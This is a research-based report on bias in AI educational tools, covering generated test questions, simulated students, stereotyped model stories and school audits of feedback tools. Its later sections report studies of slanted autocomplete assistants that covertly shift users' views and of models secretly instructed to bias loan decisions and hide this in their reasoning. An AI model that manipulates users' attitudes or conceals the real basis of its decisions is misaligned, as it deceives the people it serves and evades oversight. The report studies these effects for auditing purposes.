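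Words that pointed to an advantage for girls included "narrator", "summarize", "feelings" and "evidence", while those for boys included "growth", "decay", "rounded" and "nearest". Most of these are ordinary vocabulary from English or mathematics lessons, so Maeda and Lu conclude that much of the differential item functioning (DIF) came from content that the tests were meant to cover.

Suppose an English test covers both reading and writing, and that among students with the same total score, girls write better and boys read better. A writing question will then seem to favour girls, even though writing is what it should measure. If most of the test is about reading, the few writing questions will stand out. Removing them would reduce the number of warnings for differential item functioning (DIF) but make the test worse.

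Some of the words are harder to explain this way. "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" were associated with an advantage for White students. In one question, the phrase "dog walks" was associated with an advantage for students without disabilities, perhaps because some disabled students cannot walk a dog. But the method finds only correlations, and a name may appear in questions that are harder for another reason. The lists also included words like "a" and "two", which suggests a lot of noise. The text predicted 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4% of that between Native American and White students, a comparison with much less data.

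The study probably also understates the role of unfair content. The questions had been through a fairness review, and 37% of them came with reading or listening passages that the program was not given. Maeda and Lu warn that a program trained on these carefully reviewed, human-written questions may fail to detect even obvious bias in AI-generated ones.

### Comparing generated and human-written questions

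Duolingo's own researchers found similar amounts of differential item functioning (DIF) overall in human-written and generated content on the Duolingo English Test, an online exam, but different amounts for certain groups of test takers. People had reviewed all of the content for fairness beforehand, so the finding applies to generated content that has been reviewed, not to a model's raw output. It also shows that reviewers can miss group differences in both human-written and generated content.

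Duolingo also checks combinations of traits, such as the effect of age among test takers of the same gender. This is sensible because a question that is harder only for older women might pass separate checks for age and gender.

Muszyński and colleagues, who work at the Polish Academy of Sciences, tested questions that people had hardly touched. They removed duplicates and outright errors but otherwise used nearly all of the text as GPT-4o wrote it. In the autumn of 2024, 1,201 pupils in southern Poland answered a mixture of generated and real TIMSS questions:

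| Result | Generated | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Questions analyzed | 96 | 95 |
| Too easy or too hard | 32 | 5 |
| Low or negative discrimination | 15 | 6 |
| DIF between boys and girls | 2 | 2 |
| At least one problem of any kind | 55 | 37 |

TIMSS is a demanding standard because experts revise and test its questions over several rounds. Even so, some of the generated questions were plainly bad. One question from the project asked for the largest number that pupils could add to 84 and still get a multiple of 4, but there is no largest number.

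The equal DIF counts are weaker evidence than they look. Each question went to only about 150 boys and 150 girls, and the researchers applied a strict correction for testing many questions. By a rough calculation, a question that 70% of pupils get right would need an odds ratio of about 2.7 to be flagged. That corresponds to an ETS index of about 2.3 in absolute value, far beyond the threshold for a large difference, so the trial could have missed serious DIF in either set.

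Gender was also the only trait that the team checked for DIF. The team excluded pupils who were not native speakers. It asked pupils how many books they had at home, a rough measure of SES, but did not use the answers to look for DIF. Language may matter more than gender, because in the Smarter Balanced data the DIF index varied much more from question to question for English learners than for girls, even after allowing for sampling error.

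All three questions that favoured boys were about electrical conductivity, and one of them was AI-generated. The topic belongs in a science test, so the questions are not necessarily unfair. However, GPT-4o tended to repeat topics, and conductivity was among those it used most. One such question has little effect on a pupil's score, but a test with many of them would give boys an unintended advantage.

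Isley and colleagues ran a larger trial in American colleges, with funding from Microsoft and Harvard. About 1,200 students in 71 classes took generated exams, and nearly 500 in 20 statistics classes answered questions from a practice exam for Advanced Placement, a program of college-level courses for high school students. Students got 60% of the generated questions right and 39% of the human-written ones. Average discrimination was 1.3 for the generated questions and 1.2 for the human-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

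This is good evidence that a model can write useful exam questions, but the comparison is loose because the two sets went to different classes and mostly covered different subjects. Isley and colleagues examined general quality rather than differences between demographic groups, and a question can have high discrimination and still be unfair. For example, the question about the tip might separate strong from weak students within both groups while being harder for everyone in one of them.

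### Quizzes without a field trial

Many teachers make quizzes with AI, but one class is far too small to reveal differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose a teacher has 15 students from each of two equally able groups, whose true chances of answering a question correctly are 80% and 70%. About a third of the time, the disadvantaged group will do at least as well as the other by chance.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) gave one class of 45 university students 22 questions written by GPT-4o. They concluded that generated tests can match human-written ones, but a single class can establish little, and they had no human-written test for comparison. On five questions, the whole class got the same result. Of the other 17, ten had negative discrimination, which normally means that stronger students did worse than weaker ones. The paper gives the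 average discrimination as 0.75, but the values in its table average −0.13.

The analysis estimated each student's "ability" partly from the stars they gave the questions, so it may have measured how much students liked the quiz. The negative values therefore may not mean that the questions were bad. The paper's check for DIF compared high-scoring with low-scoring students, so it can't reveal a disadvantage for any demographic group.

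Reading the questions carefully helps less than a teacher might hope. In the Polish trial, 18 of the 32 generated questions that an expert panel had rated highly had at least one statistical problem. The other two sets of 32, which no panel had chosen, had 18 and 19 such questions. The sets came from different prompts, so the comparison is not exact, and the panel's science questions were closer to a suitable difficulty. A teacher also knows her own class better than an outside panel does.

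One biased question in a low-stakes quiz does little harm. If it lowers a group's chance of answering correctly from 80% to 70%, students in that group lose a tenth of a mark on average, and the teacher can ask the class what was confusing. If all ten questions in a quiz have the same fault, those students lose an average of one mark out of ten. That could matter if the teacher uses the quiz to decide who joins an advanced group.

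### Simulated test-takers

If models could answer questions as different kinds of students would, even a teacher could run a field trial in minutes. Models already show some promise at estimating how hard a question is for students in general. An early attempt, *Field-testing items using artificial intelligence* (2023), weakened RoBERTa, an older model, and the model's results for each question correlated at 0.39 to 0.47 with those of real examinees. The paper did not settle how to check for differential item functioning (DIF).

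Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, got better results with 631 multiple-choice questions from the US national mathematics assessment. They had models simulate classrooms of up to 300 students at four skill levels, and compared the share of simulated students who answered correctly with the share of real students who did. For a combination of three Google models, the correlations were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in grades 4, 8 and 12. Asking a model directly what percentage of students would answer correctly gave correlations close to zero.

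The simulated students were much worse at reproducing real students' mistakes. Their most common wrong answer matched that of real students on only 31 to 47% of questions, compared with the 20 to 25% expected from guessing. This matters for differential item functioning (DIF), because an unfamiliar word or custom often leads students to one particular wrong answer, such as the $6 tip.

Giving the simulated students a mix of names associated with different races and sexes raised the correlations for one model by 0.07 to 0.10. Acquaye and colleagues say they can't tell whether the names helped by triggering stereotypes or by making the prompts more specific. Random ID numbers, which carry no demographic information, produced between a third and 70% of that gain, so part of the gain probably came from variety alone.

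The simulations' results also correlated at about 0.7 with the real results for boys and girls separately. Questions that are hard for boys are mostly hard for girls too, so a simulation that ignored gender would do about as well. These correlations are therefore no evidence that the simulations can detect DIF.

Strong models have particular trouble simulating weak students. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) studied more than 20 models and found that the most capable were especially poor at suppressing their knowledge. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) found that models also have difficulty reproducing how well a reading test question separates strong readers from weak ones.

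Language models simulate students better when told which specific skills each student has and lacks than when asked to act as a weak student. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of what each simulated student could and could not do, such as subtracting simple fractions but not borrowing from a whole number. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the rank correlation between simulated and real difficulty on 15 fraction questions rose from 0.24 to 0.86. It reached 0.90 when the mix of skills matched that of the real students, but the researchers had worked out that mix from those students' answers to the same questions.

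Even then, the typical error in a question's difficulty was 0.90. On the same scale, the moderate DIF in the worked example is a difference of about 0.54. The errors would cancel out if they were identical for two simulated groups, but there is little reason to expect that.

Telling a model a student's race or gender does not replace information about the student's skills. Zhou and colleagues note that demographic descriptions had little effect on simulated answers in earlier studies. When such descriptions do change the answers, the change may be wrong. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, four models filled in a depression questionnaire as men and women, and the resulting gender DIF differed from the pattern in human data. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models describe themselves in less varied and possibly stereotyped ways when they play Hispanic,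 Middle Eastern or nonbinary people. In a real group, people misread a question for different reasons, and many don't misread it at all.

A test maker could write in the prompt that some students have never heard of tipping, and the simulated students might then get the restaurant question wrong. But she would already have to know that tipping was the problem, and test makers run field trials to discover problems they don't know about.

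## Why the differences are hard to see

Large testing programs can find a biased question because hundreds or thousands of students answer it. Most AI-generated comments, explanations and stories reach one student or one class, and nobody compiles statistics on them. A teacher may therefore read such text every day for a year without noticing a skew that would be obvious in a spreadsheet of 10,000 outputs.

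### One text has no frequency

Most of the skews researchers have measured are differences in how often something happens. Suppose a request for stronger evidence appears in 55% of a model's comments to one group of students and 50% of its comments to another (invented numbers). Any single comment would look normal with or without that request.

The number of comments needed to detect the difference depends on how much error is acceptable. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and p̄ is their average, the number of texts needed in each group is

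n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

| True rates in the two groups | Texts needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | about 1,565 |
| 50% and 60% | about 388 |
| 50% and 70% | about 93 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,319 |

A single class is far too small to show a difference between rates of 50% and 55%. With 30 comments in each group, the expected numbers of requests for evidence are 15 and 16.5. About 30% of the time, the group with the lower rate would get more requests than the other. A statistical test would detect the difference only about 7% of the time, hardly more often than it would report a difference when there was none.

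Even an extreme skew can look like a coincidence in a small sample. In the classroom stories from 2023, Maria was the struggling student in 18% of the stories about a pair of students and the star in 0.5%. A teacher who asked for ten such stories would typically get about two in which Maria struggles and none in which she is the star, and would have little reason to suspect bias.

Tan and colleagues repeated their analysis of feedback with different numbers of essays to see how much text it needed. With 300 essays per label, about 90% of the top 20 words for each comparison were statistically significant, and with all 600, all of them were. The team also found that the themes in these word lists had settled by 300 essays per label. The significance results alone don't prove that the lists had stopped changing, because more text makes even small differences significant.

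A teacher with five Hispanic students would need 60 assignments to collect 300 comments on their work. Comparing the comments would also be harder for her because her students all write different essays, whereas the experiment used the same essays for every demographic label.

### Many small differences add up

Counting one feature at a time can miss most of a difference in style. Suppose that texts from two groups differ by d = 0.1 on each of 76 features, the number in the study of application essays by Alvero et al. (the size of the difference is invented). Someone who gets one text from each group and has to guess which is which from a single feature will be right with probability

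Φ(0.1 / √2) ≈ 53%,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the features are independent, their differences combine into a distance of

D = √(76 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.87,

and the chance of guessing correctly from all of them is Φ(0.87 / √2) ≈ 73%. Averaging over several texts helps too:

| Evidence | One text from each group | Ten texts from each group |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 53% | 59% |
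| All 76 features | 73% | 97% |

A program can easily average 76 word counts, but a person reading for meaning doesn't keep a running average. The differences can therefore be real and measurable even if no reader can point to one.

Real features are correlated, which can change these figures a great deal. A text with many personal pronouns usually has many pronouns overall, so the second count adds little to the first. If every pair of features has a correlation of ρ and the group differences all go in the same direction, the distance becomes

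D = √(76 × 0.1² / (1 + 75ρ)).

If the correlation between features is ρ = 0.1, the combined difference between the groups, D, falls to 0.30, and the chance of a correct guess falls to 58%. If ρ = 0.3, the chance is 55%, barely better than with one feature.

Correlation can also make groups easier to tell apart. Suppose pronouns and verbs usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, but one group uses slightly more pronouns and slightly fewer verbs than the other. This combination is more informative because it is unusual. The distance between the groups on these two features is √(2 × 0.1² / (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.32, compared with 0.14 if the features were independent. The 73% figure therefore illustrates how differences accumulate, but the real figure depends on which features vary together. The 73% figure also depends on the program using the best weight for each feature, which it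 would have to learn from a large sample.

### Nobody sees the other version

A student who gets a comment on her essay can't see what the model would have written if the prompt had described someone else. The same problem arises with discrimination by people. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant but doesn't know how that civil servant treats everyone else.

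Comparing notes with a classmate doesn't help much, since the two essays differ. Submitting the same essay twice with different labels is better, but one repeat still tells the student very little. Suppose the model asks for evidence in 60% of comments under one label and 50% under the other:

| What the student sees | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both comments ask for evidence, or neither does | 50% |
| Only the comment with the first label asks | 30% |
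| Only the comment with the second label asks | 20% |

Half of the time she sees no difference. When she does see one, it points in the wrong direction two times out of five.

*AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of respondents knew that AI can be biased, but only 41% could confirm having encountered such bias, and 37% were unsure. "Unsure" may be the most accurate answer for someone who sees only one version of a response. The paper also describes a health query in which ChatGPT wrote "As you are a Black male" although the user had not mentioned race. The user could notice this assumption because ChatGPT stated it. If it had affected only the tone or the advice, the reply would probably have seemed ordinary.

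People can miss a pattern even when they can see all the cases. In a 1994 experiment reported in *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, participants saw the qualifications and salaries of men and women in ten departments of an invented company that underpaid one gender. They easily noticed when the better-qualified gender earned less within a department, but found discrimination harder to detect when this happened in no department, for example when better-qualified women earned slightly more than the men but less than their qualifications justified.

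*Racial bias in AI training data* (2025) reports three experiments with 769 people and a prototype program for recognizing emotions in faces. Some participants saw training photos in which all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones were Black. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, they failed to notice the pattern. They judged the program mainly by whether it performed worse for one race, although Black participants rated it as more biased when all the unhappy faces were Black. The experiments used photos rather than texts, but the pattern had no exceptions, and a difference between 50% and 55% is much harder to see.

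### When unequal treatment looks kind or correct

Tan and colleagues found extra praise in comments to some groups of students. This praise doesn't look like unfair treatment, because the student has no reason to complain and a teacher who checks the comment sees encouragement.

Research on discrimination between people suggests that such favours often go unnoticed. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes work by Phillips and Jun (2021) on decisions that favour one person and thereby harm another. People tended to see favouring as well meant and therefore less discriminatory, even when asked to take the rejected candidate's perspective. They became more suspicious if the decision maker had a selfish motive, such as wanting a favour in return.

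Jakob and colleagues studied this with decisions about pay raises. Participants first learned which performance scores earned a raise, and had to correctly predict 18 of 20 consecutive decisions before they could continue. They then looked at 256 decisions, each with the employee's photo, name and scores, and flagged those they suspected of bias. In the first study, the invented company denied raises to 32 women who deserved them and gave raises to 32 men who didn't.

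The researchers measured how well people can tell biased decisions from fair ones separately from how readily they suspect bias. Whether a decision harmed the employee had a small effect on people's ability to tell the difference and a large effect on their readiness to suspect bias. In the pilot study, participants were more likely to call a decision biased when it denied a raise than when it granted one. They also suspected bias more readily when a decision fit the familiar pattern of women losing out and men benefiting.

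A too-gentle comment on an essay should be even harder to recognize, because the student has no clear rule for how much criticism her essay deserves, as the participants had for deciding who deserved a raise. But people compete for a raise, whereas a gentle comment to one student takes nothing directly from another.

Safety training also seems to miss flattering stereotypes. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models sentences with a blank and several social groups to choose from. When the groups were races, the models refused 13.6% of the time if the sentence contained a negative description, such as "criminal", and 3.4% of the time if the description was positive. For Indian castes, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. The models were therefore less likely to refuse to call a Brahmin pure than to call a member of a lower caste polluted, although both answers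 support the same ranking.

Text can also contribute to a skewed pattern without containing any errors. A teacher checking a worksheet looks for wrong answers and confusing wording. If the arithmetic is right and Emma's hobby is baking, the teacher will find nothing to correct, no matter how many girls in the model's other worksheets also bake.

People do seem to hesitate when a stereotype appears as a plain statement. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) showed 122 Spanish speakers stereotypes taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions, such as "Men suppress their feelings", and factual statements, such as that women hold fewer positions of power. Median agreement on a five-point scale was 3 (neutral) for the stereotypes and 4 for the facts. Telling participants that some statements came from AI did not change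 how much they agreed with the stereotypes.

The comparison is imperfect because people have a good reason to agree more with true statements, whether or not they notice bias in the others. It is also of little use for understanding stories, because a story in which one boy hides his feelings contains no general claim about men for a reader to reject.

### People misjudge their own exposure

Readers may misjudge whether a text is balanced and whether it has influenced them. The best experimental evidence comes from *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In two experiments, a total of 2,582 participants wrote short essays on disputed issues. Some had a writing assistant whose autocomplete suggestions the researchers had deliberately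 slanted toward one side.

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about the use of standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, always in favour of testing, and could accept each one by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without help. Afterward, everyone answered a survey that mixed a question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the purpose of the study.

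People who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone don't explain all of the shift. About 30% of the participants with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their attitudes were also closer to its position. This comparison is less reliable because participants weren't randomly assigned to reject the suggestions. But people who disagreed with the suggestions were presumably more likely to reject them, so the comparison probably understates the effect.

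The second experiment had 1,097 participants and measured change better, because the researchers asked participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. The attitudes of participants who had the assistant again moved toward the position its suggestions favored, while the attitudes of those without it did not shift.

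Most participants did not recognize the slant. About three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This measure is imprecise, since someone may call a one-sided argument reasonable without thinking much about the word "balanced". Most participants also denied that the assistant had affected their thinking.

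In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterward. Neither approach made a measurable difference to how much participants' attitudes shifted, compared with people who got no warning. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped."

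An earlier study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), supports the main result. In it, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that argued for one side changed both what people wrote and what they said in a survey afterward. The two studies share several researchers and a similar design, so a replication by a different team would add more confidence. Neither study measured whether the change lasted for weeks or months.

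The assistant in these experiments argued openly for one side of a question, and nearly all its suggestions pointed the same way. Demographic skew differs in ways that could matter. A model that makes most engineers in its stories men isn't arguing for anything, and some of its stories contain women. Such a skew may be harder to notice but also less persuasive. The experiments didn't test whether students absorb stereotypes from practice problems or adopt a more privileged group's style. They do show that a lack of complaints from users is poor evidence that a text is balanced.

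### Models that pass bias tests and still write stereotypes

Recent models are better at rejecting a stereotype when asked about it than at avoiding it when they make up a person. If a teacher asks a chatbot whether girls are worse at physics and gets a sensible answer, that answer is weak evidence of whether the characters in the next 50 physics problems the chatbot writes will fit the stereotype.

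*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Such models get nearly perfect scores (99.7% for one Claude Opus model) on BBQ, a standard test that checks, for example, whether a model picks a stereotyped answer when a text doesn't give enough information. Most of the *StereoTales* team work at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems.

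The team told each model one fact about a main character, such as the character's religion, and gave it one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model then wrote a story of about 200 words and chose everything else itself. With 79 possible facts and ten languages, this produced about 650,000 stories. Other language models read the stories and recorded details such as the character's job, income and education.

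To find associations, the researchers divided the frequency of a trait among characters with the given fact by its frequency among all characters:

lift = P(trait | fact) / P(trait).

Associations counted only if they were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. For example, if 5% of all characters worked in finance, at least 10% of Jewish characters would have to work in finance. Each model wrote 360 stories for each fact, so this would mean 36 stories instead of 18. A reader with only two or three of the stories could not detect the difference.

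A panel of 247 people in the UK judged which associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the panel rated harmful, and about 200 that it rated harmless. All 23 models linked nonbinary characters to the arts and creative industries, and 12 linked Jewish characters to finance. More capable models did no better than others. The models also rated the associations, and tended to rate stereotypes about income, education and employment as less harmful than the panel did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful.

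The story test's results are good evidence that a high score on a multiple-choice test doesn't rule out stereotypes in stories from recent models. But the story test isn't a fairer version of BBQ, because a model can answer a BBQ question by saying it doesn't know, whereas it usually has to give a character in a story a job. The panel was also about 90% White and may have missed stereotypes that are familiar elsewhere. And each prompt contained a fact about the character, so the results don't show what the models write by default.

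*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found this gap in an earlier model, GPT-4, which looked unbiased on three standard tests but showed stereotyped associations on tasks adapted from psychology. The gap may depend on how a model produces its answer, since *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering lowers implicit bias in some cases.

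Kumar and colleagues make a stronger claim than their data support. They write that models resist stereotypes when a question is openly about bias and reproduce them when it isn't. In the task most openly about bias, models had to choose which of two groups should get authority or resources. They refused 16.1% of these prompts but chose the stereotyped option in 98% of their answers. When completing sentences, they refused 9.7% of prompts and gave a stereotyped response in 81.5% of their answers. If every reply except a refusal counts as an answer, about 82% of the choice prompts and 74% of the sentence prompts led to a stereotype. On these two tasks, the models refused more often when the question was openly about bias, but they didn't stereotype less.

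Some differences may not appear in a model's output until the task changes. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, examined the numbers inside several open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found a pattern that tracks how expert the user seems. When they changed this pattern, the models answered questions differently and behaved differently in a hiring task.

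Mentioning a user's gender, race or socioeconomic status shifted this internal pattern even in some cases where tests of the output showed no difference between groups. The shift harms nobody unless it affects the output, but a model might give two students the same short answer and then write them different long explanations because one seems to know more.

### Telling a deliberate skew from an accidental one

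People can miss a slant that researchers deliberately built in, so a developer could presumably add one without most users noticing. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Naaman called bias "explicitly built into AI interactions" a "very plausible scenario." Outputs can show that a skew exists but are much less useful for showing whether anyone intended it.

Suppose one model makes the star student White in 80% of its stories because of its training text, and another does the same because of a hidden instruction. If the two models give every possible story the same probability, no number of stories can tell them apart. In Bayes' rule, the odds that a skew is deliberate change as follows:

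new odds = old odds × P(outputs | deliberate) / P(outputs | accidental).

An instruction and old web pages in the training data would make these stories equally likely, so reading even ten million of them wouldn't change the odds between the two explanations. Outputs help only if the explanations predict different ones. For example, a sudden change between two versions of one company's model would be better explained by a new instruction than by old web pages. But an innocent change in the training data or the ratings could have the same effect.

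A pattern shared by many companies' models suggests a common source. Le Jeune and colleagues tested models from ten companies and found that a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. They suggest that shared training data and similar post-training are the likely causes. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, which fits the idea that models pick up stereotypes from text in each language. Neither result rules out intent, because companies can make the same choice on purpose. For instance, developers may have deliberately increased the number of women in stories about jobs.

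*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) has the closest test of detecting planted bias. The researchers secretly instructed models to treat some loan applicants differently and to hide this in their written reasoning. An automated search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and the direction of each. This is encouraging for finding biases that a model doesn't mention, although a slight preference would probably be harder to find than one that follows a direct order. The search identifies what affects the decisions, so it would report the same bias whether it came from a secret instruction or the training text.

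Intent can also be a matter of degree. A developer might choose a quality filter because it is cheap, learn that it ranks writing from rural schools lower, and keep it anyway. The skew is then no longer entirely accidental, even though the developer didn't set out to disadvantage those students. The model's essays would be the same whether or not the developer knew, so only evidence from inside the company, such as test results and internal messages, could show what it knew.

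## Checks, remedies and rules

A school district can test for itself whether its feedback tool changes its feedback based on how a student is described. A paired-prompt test requires student essays, an account with the tool and a few teachers with time to read. The hardest part is deciding, before seeing any results, what to compare.

### A paired-prompt audit, step by step

The district should test the product its teachers use, because the maker's standing instructions also affect the output. It should use real essays, with the names removed, picked at random from several assignments. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the words typical of comments to each racial group changed a good deal between two essay topics, so testing with a single assignment could give the wrong impression.

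Each essay then goes through the tool in several versions that differ in only one detail, such as the sentence "The student is an English learner." One version should have no label. The audit should also compare the labels with each other, because adding any label at all can change the output. If the audit uses names, it needs several per group, since a single name also suggests an age and a social class.

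Because the tool's output is partly random, the auditor must decide how many essays to use and how often to repeat each prompt. Suppose the audit counts the suggestions about the argument in each comment. The number of essays needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, is about

n = 7.85 × (τ² + 2σ²/r) / δ²,

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and r is the number of comments per version of each essay. The random spread between comments on the same version is σ, and τ is how much the label's true effect varies from essay to essay. With invented values of δ = 0.3, σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the requirements are:

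| Comments per version | Essays needed | Total comments for two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | 394 |
| 5 | 57 | 570 |
| 20 | 31 | 1,240 |

If the district has more essays, adding them is more useful than generating more comments on the same ones. Repeats help when essays are scarce, and they show how much the tool's comments vary on the same essay. The analysis should count each essay as one observation, however many comments the tool wrote on it. Treating 570 comments on 57 essays as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

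Adamczyk and colleagues checked repeatability in their counselling study by running one model five times on the cases with the least information. The runs agreed well (a correlation of 0.89), so the researchers ran each prompt only once in the main experiment. That was reasonable for averages over thousands of single-letter answers, but a district testing written comments should repeat its prompts.

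Before generating anything, the district should write down its measures and how large a difference would matter. The measures might be the number of suggestions about the argument, the share of comments that ask for evidence, and the reading level. Otherwise someone will search the comments, find a word that is more common for one group, and report it as a finding.

Even with fixed measures, 14 labels and five measures make 70 comparisons, and about three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Adamczyk and colleagues used, deals with this by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which

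p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05,

and counts the k smallest as findings. With five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The three smallest pass, whereas four would have passed without the correction. This keeps the expected share of false findings to about 5%. In the counselling study, 111 of 756 comparisons survived. If labels had made no difference, uncorrected tests would still have flagged about 38.

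Finally, teachers should read a random sample of comments next to the essays, without knowing the labels, and judge how much each comment would help the writer. Some comments reveal the label, as when GPT-3.5 wrote about "girls like us". Someone else should first black out such phrases and count them, because they are also evidence. Two teachers should read each comment. If they can't agree on which suggestions are useful, a small difference between groups won't mean much.

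### What the audit misses

Both versions of a prompt contain the same essay, so comparing the results can't reveal bias in how the tool responds to the writing itself. A tool that took a point off every essay with non-native phrasing could still pass the audit. Finding that fault requires changing the writing, as Jadhav and colleagues did in their marking study, or comparing the tool's marks on real essays with reliable human marks. Test questions need differential item functioning (DIF) checks on real students' answers.

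The audit also can't detect a slant in the default text, since every student gets the same text. To find one, the district would have to compare the tool's sample essays with its own students' writing.

Some checks work on a single text. Peng and colleagues, who examined AI-generated lessons for tutors, calculated for each word w that refers to a group

s(w) = average similarity of w to traits in list A − average similarity to traits in list B.

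They then took the difference between two groups' average scores and divided it by the standard deviation of all the scores. By the convention they adopted, 0.2 is a small effect, and only one of their four test lessons reached it. The method needs at least two groups in the same text, so it can't be used on a worksheet whose only character is a girl counting apples. For worksheets, a tally of names and roles over a whole term would be more useful.

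Any audit also covers a product only as it was on the dates of testing. Makers can change the model or the standing instructions without changing the product's name, so the district should keep its essays and prompts and run them again after a major update.

### Audits of classroom products

Common Sense Media (2025) ran the best-known outside test of bias in classroom products as part of a review of Google Classroom's Gemini assistant, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated AI teacher assistants a moderate risk overall.

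Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that reviewers at Common Sense Media asked Gemini and MagicSchool for a plan to help a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50 times with names typical of White Americans and 50 times with names typical of Black Americans, half of them male and half female. Common Sense Media said the plans for students with Black-associated names were more punitive.

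Gemini's plan for Annie recommended "consistent positive reinforcement" and calm responses to aggression. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors." For Kareem, it mentioned neither reinforcement nor how to respond to aggression. Three plans are weak evidence of bias, because the same prompt with the same name can also produce different plans. Chalkbeat's article doesn't report how often each kind of advice appeared, and Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants*, a summary for schools, gives recommendations but no counts.

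Fifty plans per group are enough to find a large difference. If a recommendation appears in 50% of one group's plans and 77% of the other's, a test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 50% and 60%, the test would usually miss it.

Google and MagicSchool told Chalkbeat they could not replicate the findings. Google still turned off the shortcut that offered teachers these plans so it could do more testing. MagicSchool said it warns users about bias, tells them not to enter students' names, and was working with Common Sense Media on better bias detection.

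The makers' failure to replicate the result is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts and names they used and how many times they ran them. A small repeat test could easily miss a real difference, and a product update between the tests could have removed one. Asking teachers to leave out names is sensible, but a teacher writing a plan for a particular child will often type the name anyway. MagicSchool could remove names automatically, which would be more reliable than a warning.

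Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said companies should consider withdrawing their tools for behavior plans until the tools improve. The organization also advises teachers not to use AI for special-education plans or progress reports. This caution seems justified for behavior plans even if the size of the bias is uncertain, because one plan can affect how a school treats a child for months.

A later review, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), rated Google's school chatbot, Gemini, high risk overall but moderate risk for fairness. Gemini responded well to openly stereotyped questions, but it wrote lessons on California's missions mainly from the Spanish point of view and set word problems about Africa in stereotypically rural places. Administrators could turn the chatbot on or off for groups of users but couldn't disable individual features. A district that found bias in one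 feature would therefore have to tell teachers not to use that feature or give up the whole product.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Withholding identity labels** is the simplest remedy. If two students hand in the same essay and the prompt contains nothing about either of them, the tool has no basis for treating them differently. But both students get the default feedback, which in Tan and colleagues' experiment was closer to the comments for weak students than to those for strong ones. The tool can still react to dialect or phrasing, and it may miss a learning need.

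**Specific facts about a student** also help reduce bias, although the best evidence comes from invented cases. In the counselling study, label effects shrank by almost two-thirds when the models were given grades and attendance. This didn't work for DeepSeek's reasoning model, which still rated labelled students an average of 0.29 points above unlabelled ones.

Facts can also reverse a bias. One question was whether a student's difficulties came from a lack of effort or from outside circumstances. When the description contained vague praise, the models attributed difficulties to a lack of effort more for immigrant students than for "a student", by 0.25 points. When it gave average grades and attendance, they did so less, by 0.30 points. Results for working-class students changed in almost the same way. The answers became more sympathetic to these students, but the gap was no smaller.

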